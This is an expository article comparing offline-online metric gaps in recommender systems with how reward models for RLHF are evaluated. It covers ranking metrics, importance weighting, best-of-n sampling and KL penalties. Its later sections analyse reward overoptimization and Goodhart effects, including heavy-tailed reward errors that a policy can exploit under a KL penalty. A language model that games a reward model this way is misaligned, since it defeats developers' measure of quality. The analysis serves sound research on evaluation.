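# What offline-online metric gaps in recommender systems teach about evaluating reward models

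## How recommenders and reward models are scored before use

A recommender system picks a few items to show a person from a catalogue too large to browse, such as films on Netflix, videos on YouTube or products in a web shop. A reward model takes a prompt and a language model's answer and returns a score for the answer's quality. Developers build the reward model from a large set of human or AI preferences between answers, then train the language model to produce answers that get higher scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and became widely known through ChatGPT.

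Recommender systems and reward models developed in separate fields, but developers of both want to know before release how a system will behave with real people, and they have only old data to judge by. Recommender engineers have compared scores on old data with the behaviour of live users for more than a decade. Such comparisons have a shorter history for reward models, which are still usually tested by how often they give the better of two stored answers the higher score. How much the recommender results can teach about testing reward models depends on how closely the two procedures match. In both fields, a policy is the system that acts, whether a recommender choosing items or a language model producing answers.

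### From a log of clicks to a live test

Every time someone clicks, rates, buys or plays something, the platform stores a record. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues, 2026) represents each record as a triple of user, item and attributes, such as the type of action and the time. Star ratings and likes are explicit signals of preference. Clicks, views and purchases are implicit signals, which are far more plentiful but only indirect evidence. A missing record is weaker evidence still, because someone who never watched a film may dislike it or may never have come across it. What people came across depended on the recommender running at the time, called the logging policy.

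Engineers can test a new recommender without showing its recommendations to users by splitting the log into three parts. The system learns from a training set, engineers tune its settings on a validation set, and they keep a test set for the final score, with shares of perhaps 80, 10 and 10 percent. They can split the log at random or by date. Hidasi and Czapp (2023), in *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems*, object to random splits because these let a system learn from events later than the ones it has to predict, which no live system can do. After training and tuning, the recommender predicts the events in the test set, and a formula turns its predictions into an offline metric, which is a score computed on data collected earlier.

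The standard metric for predicted star ratings is root mean square error (RMSE), which was used to score entries in the Netflix Prize, a public contest that ran from 2006 to 2009. RMSE is the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. If a system predicts 4, 3 and 5 stars and the user gave 5, 3 and 3, the squared errors are 1, 0 and 4, their mean is about 1.67, and the RMSE is about 1.29 stars.

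Most services show a ranked list, though, and people pay more attention to its top. Discounted cumulative gain (DCG) takes account of this by dividing the relevance of each item by a number that grows with its position i:

DCG = sum over positions i of relevance(i) / log₂(i + 1)

Discounted cumulative gain (DCG) gives an item in first place a weight of 1, in second place 0.63, in third 0.50, in fourth 0.43 and in fifth 0.39. Jeunen, Potapov and Ustimenko (2023), in *On (Normalised) Discounted Cumulative Gain as an Off-Policy Evaluation Metric*, interpret these weights as a guess at the probability that a user looks at each position. Normalized DCG (nDCG) divides the DCG of a ranking by the DCG of the best possible order, so a perfect ranking scores 1.

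Suppose the test set shows that a user watched two films, and the recommender put them in second and fifth place. With relevance 1 for a watched film and 0 for any other, the DCG is 0.63 + 0.39 = 1.02. The best order would put them first and second, for a DCG of 1 + 0.63 = 1.63, so the nDCG is 1.02 / 1.63, or 0.62. Moving the lower film from fifth place to fourth raises the nDCG to 0.65, while moving the upper one from second to first raises it to 0.85. Engineers average the nDCG over all test users. Recall and mean reciprocal rank (MRR) are simpler ranking scores that are also common. Recall is the share of held-out items that reach the top of the list, and MRR is the average of 1 divided by the position of the correct item.

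A recommender that does well offline may go on to an A/B test, an experiment that randomly assigns users to the old system or the new one. The test produces an online metric, a quantity measured on live users, such as the click-through rate (the share of recommendations that people click). Jeunen and Hidasi both treat A/B tests as better evidence than offline results, but they also describe the drawbacks. Engineers must bring the new system up to production standard, wait days or weeks for a significant difference, and accept that some users may get worse recommendations in the meantime. Most academic researchers have no platform for running A/B tests. Mancino and colleagues cite a count by Zangerle and Bauer in which more than 70 percent of published recommender studies rely on offline evaluation.

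Hidasi and Czapp describe the A/B test as an approximation of the recommender's true goal, limited to what a business can measure. That goal is a long-term outcome that the operator or the user ultimately cares about. For Netflix, a monthly subscription service, it is largely whether members stay. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015), in *The Netflix Recommender System*, already described A/B tests aimed at retention alongside offline experiments on past viewing. Because long-term outcomes arrive late and are noisy, engineers look for surrogates, which are short-term measures that predict them. *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, from Google, describes how to find surrogates by taking people who initially visit a platform equally often and identifying patterns of behaviour that predict who will be visiting more often five months later.

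Netflix tested GenRec, a ranker built on a large language model, in two steps (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026). It first compared GenRec with its existing ranker on mean reciprocal rank (MRR), then ran it on about 10 percent of traffic for four weeks and tracked both short-term and long-term metrics.

### From pairs of answers to a trained language model

Reward models are trained on comparisons between answers. A rater, human or AI, sees a prompt with two answers and picks one, which is labeled "chosen" while the other is labeled "rejected". Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer need not be correct, since both may be wrong and the chosen one only less so.

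The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden strength r, and that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference in strength:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a probability of one half of being preferred, and a lead of 2 points raises the higher-scoring response's probability to 0.88. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change these probabilities, so a reward of 3.0 has no meaning by itself. Developers build the reward model by adding a small output layer to a language model so that it produces one number. They then adjust the weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of −ln P(chosen preferred to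 rejected) over the training pairs.

The test uses pairs kept out of training. Pairwise accuracy is the share of them in which the reward model scores the chosen answer higher:

pairwise accuracy = (pairs with r(chosen) > r(rejected)) / (all pairs)

Five invented pairs show the arithmetic.

| Pair | Score of chosen answer | Score of rejected answer | Difference | Bradley-Terry probability | Counts as correct |
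|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 0.85 | yes |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.52 | yes |
| 3 | −0.3 | 1.2 | −1.5 | 0.18 | no |
| 4 | 3.0 | −1.0 | 4.0 | 0.98 | yes |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.60 | yes |

Four of the five are correct, so the accuracy is 80 percent. Pair 2 counts as much as pair 4, although the model barely separated the two answers in pair 2. The training loss, unlike accuracy, depends on the size of the difference, and pair 3 alone accounts for more than half of the total loss. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50 percent on pairs, but only 25 percent on most items in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which set one good answer against three bad ones.

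A developer who is satisfied with the reward model's accuracy can use it in two main ways. The simpler one is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model generates n answers to the same prompt and the reward model scores each one. If four answers score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user gets the one that scored 0.7. This method doesn't change the language model's weights.

In policy-gradient training, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The cycle then repeats with new answers. PPO (proximal policy optimization), RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) and GRPO (group relative policy optimization) are versions of this method. They differ mainly in how they decide whether an answer did better than expected. PPO trains a second model to predict the reward, while RLOO and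 GRPO compare the answer with others to the same prompt.

Left to itself, this process can carry a model a long way from where it started. Most developers therefore subtract a penalty and maximize

average reward − β × KL(trained policy ‖ starting model)

KL divergence measures how far the trained policy has moved from the starting model. To estimate it, one samples answers from the trained policy and averages the natural logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability under that policy to its probability under the starting model. An answer that has become five times as likely contributes ln 5, or about 1.6 nats, to the average. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model, which leaves it less room to increase its reward. Lambert notes that one can measure the same distance for best-of-n sampling, which allows a comparison between the two methods.

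### How far the two procedures correspond

| | Recommender | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Stored data | log of clicks, ratings, plays | pairs of answers with a recorded preference |
| Source of the data | the logging policy | one or more language models |
| Object under test | the recommender | the reward model |
| Offline metric | RMSE, nDCG, MRR | pairwise accuracy |
| Next step | A/B test | best-of-n sampling or policy-gradient training, then tests of the resulting policy |
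| Online metric | click-through rate, viewing | users' ratings of a chatbot's answers |
| Long-term outcome | staying with the service for months | lasting benefit to the user |

The analogy between recommenders and reward models is weakest in what gets tested. An engineer who computes nDCG for a new ranker has usually scored the system that will go live, apart from any business rules the platform applies to its output. A developer who computes pairwise accuracy has scored a reward model, but most users will interact only with the language model trained with it. That language model does not exist yet, and it will also depend on the starting model, the training algorithm, the prompts and the KL penalty weight β. The test is therefore one step further from the outcome. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the same problem in RLHF. Ordinary preference learning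 fits a function to comparisons and uses it to make further comparisons, whereas RLHF uses the function to train an agent, and a function that compares well may still yield a poor policy. Best-of-n sampling lies in between, since the reward model still compares finished answers.

The objective that engineers give a recommender to maximize resembles a reward model. In *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix*, Pan, Tang and colleagues (2024) call it a proxy reward and define it as a function of what a member does with a recommended title. The simplest version is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, while richer versions also use whether the member finished the show and gave it a thumbs-up. Netflix tests a new proxy reward by training a recommender on it and A/B testing that recommender. The equivalent for a language model would be to train a policy against each candidate reward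 model and try each policy on users, which is far more work than counting how many preference pairs a reward model ranks correctly.

Other platforms build such objectives in different ways. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) starts from a weighted average of signals such as clicks, shares and viewing time, and learns weights that serve an overall goal like retention. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), from YouTube, uses predictions of short-term behaviour to assemble a list that aims for long-term satisfaction. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), one model predicts whether a user will open an item and another predicts what the user will do next, and the reward adds up the value of those predicted actions. GenRec is the closest to RLHF. Separate reward models weight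 every past engagement, with higher weights for kinds of engagement that tend to go with members returning or exploring more of the catalogue, and the ranker learns more from the heavily weighted examples.

Even so, GenRec's reward models weight actions that members actually took. But in policy-gradient training, a language model writes answers that nobody has rated, and the training reinforces those that the reward model scores highly.

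### Three gaps between a score and an outcome

An offline score can be a poor guide for at least three separate reasons, and fixing one may not fix the others. People in both fields tend to describe them as a single mismatch.

The data gap is the difference between past data and live behaviour. A recommender's log contains reactions only to what the logging policy showed, but a new recommender will show other things, to people whose tastes have changed. For reward models, the gap depends on where the stored answers came from. On-policy data are outputs from the policy being trained, and off-policy data are outputs from any other source, such as an older model or a competitor's. Practitioners use "on-policy" loosely, and Lambert observes that for preference data it often means answers from the current family of models. Preference pairs also become outdated because each round of training changes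 the policy. An A/B test avoids the data gap by measuring live behaviour directly, and fresh human ratings of the policy's latest answers avoid it for reward models.

The optimization gap is the difference between how well a score reflects true quality before anyone optimizes for it and how well it does afterwards. Clicks in a log may be a fair sign of interest, but Pan and colleagues warn that a ranker trained hard on clicks can learn to promote clickbait. In RLHF this is called overoptimization, where further training raises the reward model's score while true quality stalls or falls. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy earns more reward, even on new prompts, but the reward is an imperfect measure of quality. To observe overoptimization, researchers need to know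 the true quality, and collecting enough human ratings is expensive. Many experiments therefore use a strong reward model as a simulated human judge, so that the "true" reward is known by construction.

The horizon gap is the difference between short-term and long-term results. A four-week A/B test cannot record a cancellation in a member's sixth month. Similarly, a user may give a chatbot's advice a thumbs-up and regret following it months later. Surrogates are short-term measures used to predict long-term outcomes, and they work as long as the relation between the two holds. Training a ranker on a surrogate can weaken that relation, so a team that tries to close the horizon gap this way may create an optimization gap instead.

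## Theory: why past data misjudges a new system

People rate the films they chose to watch and click on the items a recommender showed them, so a log mostly covers items that users expected to like or that the old system predicted they would like. A test set taken from the same log has the same selection bias, so an offline metric can be accurate for the log but misleading about the rest of the catalogue.

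### Ratings go missing in a pattern

Gaps in a log would do little harm if they were unrelated to people's opinions. The usual statistical condition is that ratings are "missing at random", meaning that the chance a rating is missing may depend on ratings the platform has seen, but not on the missing rating itself. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2011), in *Recommender Systems*, imagine a service that violates this condition by recording only five-star ratings. A model trained on this log learns to predict five stars for everything, and its measured error is zero because the test set also contains only fives. If users would have given every unrated item one star, the model's error on those items is as large as possible.

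*Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) reports a milder version of this pattern among listeners of LaunchCast, Yahoo's internet radio service. In a survey from August and September 2006, about 65 percent of listeners said that their opinion of a song affects whether they rate it. When asked how often they rate songs, 94 percent said "very often" for songs they love, against 78 percent for songs they hate and 37 percent for songs they feel neutral about. The survey then asked each listener to rate ten songs picked at random from a set of 1,000. Ratings of four and five stars were many times rarer for these songs than for songs that the same listeners had chosen to rate. In about 1,700 cases, the listener had already rated the random song, and the old and new ratings agreed well, so listeners had not simply become stricter.

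The random songs also allowed a check of the offline test itself. Marlin and Zemel (2009), in *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data*, trained five rating predictors on songs that listeners had chosen to rate, then tested them on held-out songs of the same kind and on the random songs. One predictor grouped listeners by taste and ignored the reasons for missing ratings. Two others used the same grouping but added a simple model of how a listener's opinion of a song affects the chance that they rate it. On listener-chosen songs, the first predictor had significantly lower error than the other two. On random songs, it had higher error than both, so an engineer with only the listener-chosen test set would have picked the wrong predictor.

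Marlin and Zemel consider the random songs the better test, because a recommender has to judge songs that the user hasn't rated yet. But most random songs get low ratings, so when a model has to rank ten of them, its score partly measures how well it tells bad songs from slightly less bad ones.

### Weighting each event by how likely it was

If the platform knows how likely each rating was to appear in the log, it can correct for the uneven way ratings go missing. In *Recommendations as Treatments*, Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) compare recommending an item to giving a patient a drug, because we see only the result of the treatment given and have to work out the results of the others. They divide the error on each observed rating by the probability of observing that rating, called the propensity. A rating that had a 1 in 20 chance of appearing counts 20 times, because it also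 stands for 19 similar ratings that are missing.

They tried this on a set of film ratings in which they had filled in every missing rating, so they knew any predictor's true error. They revealed about 5 percent of the ratings, with low ratings less likely to appear, and tested two deliberately flawed predictors. One predicted five stars for some one-star films, and the other predicted five stars for some four-star films. Their true mean absolute errors were 0.102 and 0.026 stars, respectively. The ordinary test gave 0.011 and 0.173, ranking the worse predictor first because few one-star ratings were revealed. The weighted test gave 0.102 and 0.026 on average.

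The same idea can estimate how well a new policy would do from a log of the old one. Suppose a policy shows one item per visit, and an item's click rate is its average reward. The value of the new policy is the sum, over all items, of the probability of showing the item times its click rate. Multiplying and dividing by the old policy's probability changes nothing:

value of new policy = Σ p_new(item) × click rate(item) = Σ p_old(item) × [p_new(item) / p_old(item)] × click rate(item)

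The right-hand side is an average over what the old policy showed, and the log is a sample of that. Engineers can therefore estimate it by multiplying each logged click by the ratio in brackets, called the importance weight, and averaging over all logged visits. This method is called inverse propensity scoring (IPS). The estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over many logs.

In a hypothetical log of 1,000 visits, the old policy shows item A with probability 0.9 and item B with 0.1. The new policy would show A with probability 0.2 and B with 0.8.

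| | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| Times shown by the old policy | 900 | 100 |
| Clicks | 90 | 30 |
| Importance weight | 0.2 / 0.9 = 0.22 | 0.8 / 0.1 = 8 |
| Weighted clicks | 20 | 240 |

The old policy's click rate is 120 / 1,000, or 12 percent. The estimate for the new policy is 260 / 1,000, or 26 percent, which matches the rate calculated from the two items' click rates (0.2 × 10 percent + 0.8 × 30 percent). But 240 of the 260 weighted clicks come from 30 real clicks on B. Five fewer clicks on B, which could easily happen by chance, would lower the estimate to 22 percent.

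### When the old system never showed what the new one favours

Unlike the noise from rare items, the error from items that the old policy never showed does not shrink as the log grows. Suppose the new policy instead shows A with probability 0.2, B with 0.3 and a new item C with 0.5. The log has no visits with C, so C adds nothing to the estimate. A contributes 2 percentage points and B contributes 9, for an estimate of 11 percent, which makes the new policy look slightly worse than the old one. The true click rate could be anywhere from 11 percent, if nobody clicks on C, to 61 percent, if everybody does.

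IPS is unbiased only if the old policy had some chance of showing everything the new one might show. This condition is called overlap or common support. Many recommenders violate it, since a ranker that always shows its highest-scoring items gives every other list a probability of zero. A platform can create overlap by adding some randomness to what it shows, but some users will then get worse recommendations.

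Ranked lists can make the weights enormous. Five places can be filled from 200 items in about 300 billion ways, and even a randomized policy shows almost all of these lists with tiny probabilities. Engineers often cap the weights to limit the noise. In the two-item example, a cap of 2 reduces B's weighted clicks from 240 to 60 and the estimate from 26 percent to 8 percent, below the old policy's 12. Capping penalizes a new policy for showing items that the old one rarely showed, even if those items are the reason it is better. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of visits, called normalizing, raises the capped estimate to 20 percent, which is still too low but ranks the two policies correctly.

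### How the estimates did against real A/B tests

By the late 2010s, two companies had compared such estimates with their own live experiments. In *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems*, Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues (2018) used 39 A/B tests from Criteo, an advertising company that recommends products in banners. The tests covered a few hundred billion recommendations. For each test, they used only the old system's log to estimate how much a click-based metric would change, then compared that estimate with the change in the live test.

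Capping alone was unlikely to work. In one test, the cap had to be below 100 for the noise to be low enough to detect a 1 percent improvement, but above 10^23 to guarantee low bias. Gilotte and colleagues therefore set the cap at 100 and tried to correct for the bias. Ordinary normalizing assumes that the new policy does equally well on the recommendations that the cap affects and on the rest. That assumption fails if, for example, the new policy mostly changes what big spenders see. The researchers designed two estimators that normalize more locally, one within groups of visits with similar expected clicks and the other for each visit separately.

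| Estimator | Correlation with live change | Share of predicted improvements that were real | Share of real improvements missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped | −0.15 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Capped and normalized | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Normalized within groups | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Normalized for each visit | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.16 |

With only 39 tests, these figures are uncertain, and the capped estimator's correlation could well be positive. Still, the capped estimator missed nearly two thirds of the real improvements, because it consistently underestimated new systems. Gilotte and colleagues consider this worse than a false alarm, which wastes one A/B test, because an improvement that fails the offline test is never tested live. Even the best estimator left most of the variation in live results unexplained, and almost half of the improvements it predicted were not real.

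Spotify had an easier problem because its recommenders chose from only about 200 playlists plus the user's recent listening. *Offline Evaluation to Make Decisions About Playlist Recommendation Algorithms* (Gruson, Chandar and colleagues, 2019) compares 12 of these recommenders. Spotify had tested all 12 on users in the summer of 2018, counting how often someone who saw a playlist streamed a track from it for at least 30 seconds. The paper scores the offline estimates with Kendall's tau, which is the share of the 66 pairs of recommenders that the estimates put in the same order as the live test, minus the share they put in the opposite order.

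With a cap of 100 and no normalizing, tau was 0.33, which means 44 of the 66 pairs were in the right order, where guessing would give 33 on average. Nearly all the estimated differences were statistically significant, even though a third of the pairs were in the wrong order, and the system ranked first was the fourth worst in the live test. With a cap of 100,000 and normalizing, tau rose to 0.64, or 54 of 66 pairs, and the two best systems in the live test took the top two places. Gruson and colleagues conclude that properly conducted offline experiments predict live results. However, they found the best setting by comparing several settings against the known live results, so tau may be lower than 0.64 for a new set of recommenders.

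They also tried a log in which Spotify had shown playlists in random order to a small group of users. The random order guarantees overlap, but the log contained only 6,285 sessions, and tau was 0.39.

### How an A/B test can be the worse judge

Both companies treated the A/B test result as the truth. In *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods*, Konishi, Ushiku and Saito (2026) found that an A/B test can pick the wrong algorithm more often than IPS does on old data. They simulated both methods on KuaiRec, a dataset from the video app Kuaishou that records how much 1,411 users watched of each of 3,327 videos. Because the dataset has no gaps, they knew which of two algorithms was better. In 10,000 trials with two fairly similar algorithms, the A/B test picked the worse one 27.5 percent of the time. IPS picked it 9.1 percent of the time, using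 only a log from the worse algorithm.

IPS was less precise than the A/B test at estimating how well the better algorithm would do. Its advantage lay in the comparison, whose noise follows a standard formula:

variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

An A/B test measures A and B on separate groups of users, so the errors are independent and the covariance is zero. If group A happens to contain keen viewers and group B bored ones, the test may favour A even if A is no better. IPS estimates both from the same log, so a log full of keen viewers inflates both estimates, and much of the error cancels when one is subtracted from the other. If each A/B estimate has a standard deviation of 1, the difference has a standard deviation of 1.41. If the IPS estimates have standard deviations of 1 and 1.5 but a correlation of 0.9, the difference has a standard deviation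 of only 0.74. In the simulation, the A/B test overestimated the worse algorithm, underestimated the better one and chose wrongly in 20.3 percent of trials, compared with 3.4 percent for IPS.

The advantage depends on the two algorithms being similar. If they differ a lot, the weights grow and IPS becomes unstable. The simulation also favored IPS because users' tastes never changed and the exact probabilities of showing each video were available. Chance matters less in a large live test. At Spotify, with over 40 million observations per system, 65 of the 66 pairs differed significantly.

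In practice, this work helps more with analyzing A/B tests than with replacing them. Konishi and colleagues propose an estimator that compares each algorithm with an imaginary one in between, using the log from that algorithm's own group of users. The weights in the final formula cannot grow without limit because they lie between −1 and 1. In the simulation, the estimator reached the same error rate as the usual comparison of averages with one quarter to one half as many users. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) had already used importance weights to reduce the error of A/B tests of similar policies.

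### The same weights for language models

A language model developer can face the same problem as a recommender engineer. Suppose the developer has 1,000 answers from the starting model, each with a human rating, and wants to estimate, without collecting more ratings, how good best-of-16 answers would be on average. The starting model is the logging policy, and best-of-16 sampling is the new policy.

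In this case, the importance weights follow from a short calculation, which Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) set out in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. Let u be an answer's score percentile, the share of the starting model's answers to the same prompt that the reward model scores lower. For an answer drawn from the starting model, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n answers has a percentile below u only if all n of them do, which has probability uⁿ. The derivative of uⁿ gives the probability density of the winning percentile, and since the starting model's density is 1 everywhere, it is also the weight:

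weight(u) = n × u^(n−1)

For n = 16, a stored answer at the 50th percentile has a weight of 0.0005, one at the 90th percentile has 3.3, and the very best have 16. The top tenth of stored answers carries 81 percent of the total weight, so most of the 1,000 ratings hardly affect the estimate.

A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, roughly the number of fresh ratings that would give the same precision. It equals the number of stored answers divided by the mean squared weight. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) shows that estimates of bounded quantities are reliable if the number of samples is much larger than the mean squared weight. For best-of-n, the mean squared weight is the integral of n² × u^(2n−2) from 0 to 1, which is n² / (2n − 1). With n = 16, this is 256 / 31, or about 8.3, so the 1,000 stored answers give roughly the same precision as 120 fresh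 ratings.

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of these weights over the new policy's answers, and it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n.

| n | Mean squared weight | 1,000 stored answers count as about | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.3 | 440 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 8.3 | 120 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 32 | 31 | 3.17 |
| 256 | 128 | 8 | 4.55 |

Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL formula is an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. It is nearly exact if the model rarely writes the same answer twice. If a prompt has only two possible answers, equally likely, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. The weights above also assume that the model rarely repeats an answer.

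Best-of-n sampling is a fairly gentle case because it only returns answers that the starting model wrote, so overlap is guaranteed if the stored answers come from that model. Policy-gradient training can move much further from the starting model. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that the number of samples needed grows roughly as e^KL, provided that the logarithm of the weight stays close to its average. That is about 150 samples at 5 nats, 22,000 at 10 nats and 5 × 10^8 at 20 nats. Divergence adds up over tokens, the word pieces that a language model writes one at a time, so an average of only 0.04 nats per token reaches 20 nats over a 500-token answer. Best-of-n would need more than a billion answers per prompt to diverge that far.

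These numbers are order-of-magnitude estimates. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) points out that the theorem is more precise than the e^KL rule it is known for, because the error bound also depends on a margin above that threshold and on how often the logarithm of the weight far exceeds its average. The lower limit also applies to the worst case. If all answers were equally good, for example, a normalized estimate would be right with any sample.

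The mean squared weight can give a much higher estimate of the required sample size than e^KL. For example, if each stored sample is a sequence of 100 fair-coin tosses and the target coin lands heads 70 percent of the time, the KL rule gives about 3,700 samples, give or take a sizeable factor, while the mean squared weight is about 2.8 million. Most of the difference comes from extremely rare sequences with huge weights. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) describes the extreme case, in which the mean squared error is infinite but the typical error may be moderate.

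Unlike recommender engineers, developers of language models can have paid raters judge a new policy's answers before any user sees them. These ratings need no reweighting, so 1,000 of them give an effective sample size of 1,000 at any KL divergence between the new policy and the old one. The other way to avoid the weights is to predict the missing outcomes, which recommender researchers call the direct method. It is less noisy than IPS, but every error in the predictions carries over into the estimate. For a language model, the obvious source of predictions is the reward model. Averaging its scores over a new policy's answers is a direct-method estimate, so it cannot reveal the reward model's mistakes.

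### What follows for pairwise accuracy

The weight calculation does not imply that a reward model benchmark needs 500 million pairs, because it concerns the value of a policy, meaning the average quality of its answers, while pairwise accuracy measures reward model error. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this error from policy regret, which is the true reward lost by training a policy on an imperfect reward model instead of the true reward. If a reward model gets 80 percent of 1,000 pairs right, the standard error of that figure is about 1.3 percentage points, however far a policy later moves, so the figure is a sound estimate of accuracy on pairs of that kind.

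Overlap matters because a policy may depend on pairs unlike those in the test set. Suppose each test pair consists of two random answers from the starting model. Only about 10 of 1,000 pairs would then have both answers in the top tenth by score, which supplies 81 percent of best-of-16 winners. If the reward model did no better than a coin toss on those 10 pairs, its overall accuracy would fall only from 80 percent to 79.7. Reweighting the pairs could estimate accuracy on best-of-16 answers, but each pair's weight would be the product of its two answers' weights, and the 1,000 pairs would be only about as informative as 15 unweighted ones. Reweighting also requires knowing how likely each answer was under the model that generated it, which is hard for a benchmark with answers from many models.

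Poor overlap doesn't show that the reward model is wrong, either. IPS can't evaluate an item that the old system never showed, but a reward model can score any answer. What it learned from rated answers may generalize to unfamiliar ones. A test on stored pairs can't confirm this for answers unlike the ones it contains, and such answers become more common as training moves the policy away from its starting point. That may help explain why, in Wen and colleagues' experiments, accuracy predicted the results of best-of-n sampling better than those of PPO.

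## Theory: what pairwise accuracy leaves out once a policy is trained

A developer can close the data gap by testing a reward model on correctly labelled pairs of fresh answers from the language model about to be trained, but the optimization gap remains. Pairwise accuracy only counts correctly ordered pairs, but the result of training also depends on which answers get the highest scores, how far apart the scores are and which answers the policy already tends to write.

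### When the errors are pure noise

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, following a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant. The mildest, regressional Goodhart, requires only that a measure be imperfectly correlated with the goal. A basketball team that recruits by height alone gets tall players who are not as good as their height suggests.

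Wen and colleagues apply this idea to reward models. They assume that a score is the true reward plus independent noise, and that both follow normal distributions:

score = true reward + noise

Let ρ be the correlation between score and true reward across the starting model's answers to a prompt. Wen and colleagues express pairwise accuracy as an integral and solve it numerically. The integral also has a closed form, which is not in their paper but can be derived in a few steps.

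Take two random answers. The difference between their scores and the difference between their true rewards are both normal with mean zero, and their correlation is again ρ. The reward model orders the pair correctly if the two differences have the same sign. By Sheppard's theorem, as *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (2010) gives it, both are positive with probability 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π). Both are negative equally often, so doubling gives the accuracy a:

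a = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

*The Bivariate Normal Copula* (2009) gives Kendall's tau for two normal variables as (2/π) arcsin(ρ). Pairwise accuracy is (1 + tau)/2, so substituting this tau gives the same formula.

The next step is to work out what a high score is worth. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that if an answer scores s points above average, its true reward is on average only a fraction of s above average. The fraction is the variance of the true reward divided by the variance of the score, which equals ρ². Solving the accuracy formula for ρ gives ρ = −cos(πa), and therefore:

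real share of a gain in score = ρ² = cos²(πa)

| Pairwise accuracy | Correlation ρ | Real share of the gain in score, ρ² |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 65% | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 75% | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.90 |

In best-of-16 sampling, the developer keeps whichever of 16 answers the reward model scores highest. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. At 75 percent accuracy, the noise has the same variance as the true reward, so the scores have 1.41 times the standard deviation of the true rewards. Measured in standard deviations of true reward, the winning answer scores 2.50 above average but is only 1.25 better, so the real share of the apparent gain is one half, or ρ². A perfect reward model would have found answers 1.77 better, so the developer gets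 71 percent of the possible gain, which is ρ. At 65 percent accuracy, 21 percent of the apparent gain is real, and the developer gets 45 percent of the possible gain.

In this model, accuracy captures everything about the reward model that matters for selection. The true reward also always rises with the score, though more slowly, so no amount of optimization makes the answers worse. But Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall in their experiments, and they conclude that noise of this kind can't be the whole explanation.

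### Which assumptions fail

The formula applies to random pairs of answers from the starting model. Many benchmarks instead pair a clearly good answer with a clearly bad one, which raises accuracy without improving the reward model. In the example above, a reward model with 75 percent accuracy on random pairs would get 92 percent on pairs whose true rewards differ by two standard deviations. Rater mistakes also change measured accuracy, usually lowering it. Readers therefore can't simply look up a published benchmark score in the table.

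The noise may also have heavier tails than a normal distribution, which makes extreme errors much more common. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) also models the measure as the sum of the goal and noise. In this model, if the noise follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest values of the measure.

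Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty gives no protection when the reward model's error is heavy-tailed. Suppose the error exceeds any value t above 1 with probability 1/t³. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion answers. A policy that produces them in 1 percent of its answers, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by about 15 points with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats from the original policy. If the error were normal with standard deviation 1, a policy with the same divergence could raise the average error by at most 0.55 points. The true quality of the heavy-tailed policy hardly changes, because 99 percent of its answers are no better than before.

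Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models and found mostly light ones. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring one in 1 percent of its answers would raise its average reward by less than 0.03 points, with a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the original policy. The search covered only a small part of the possible sequences, but it gives no sign that heavy tails are the usual problem.

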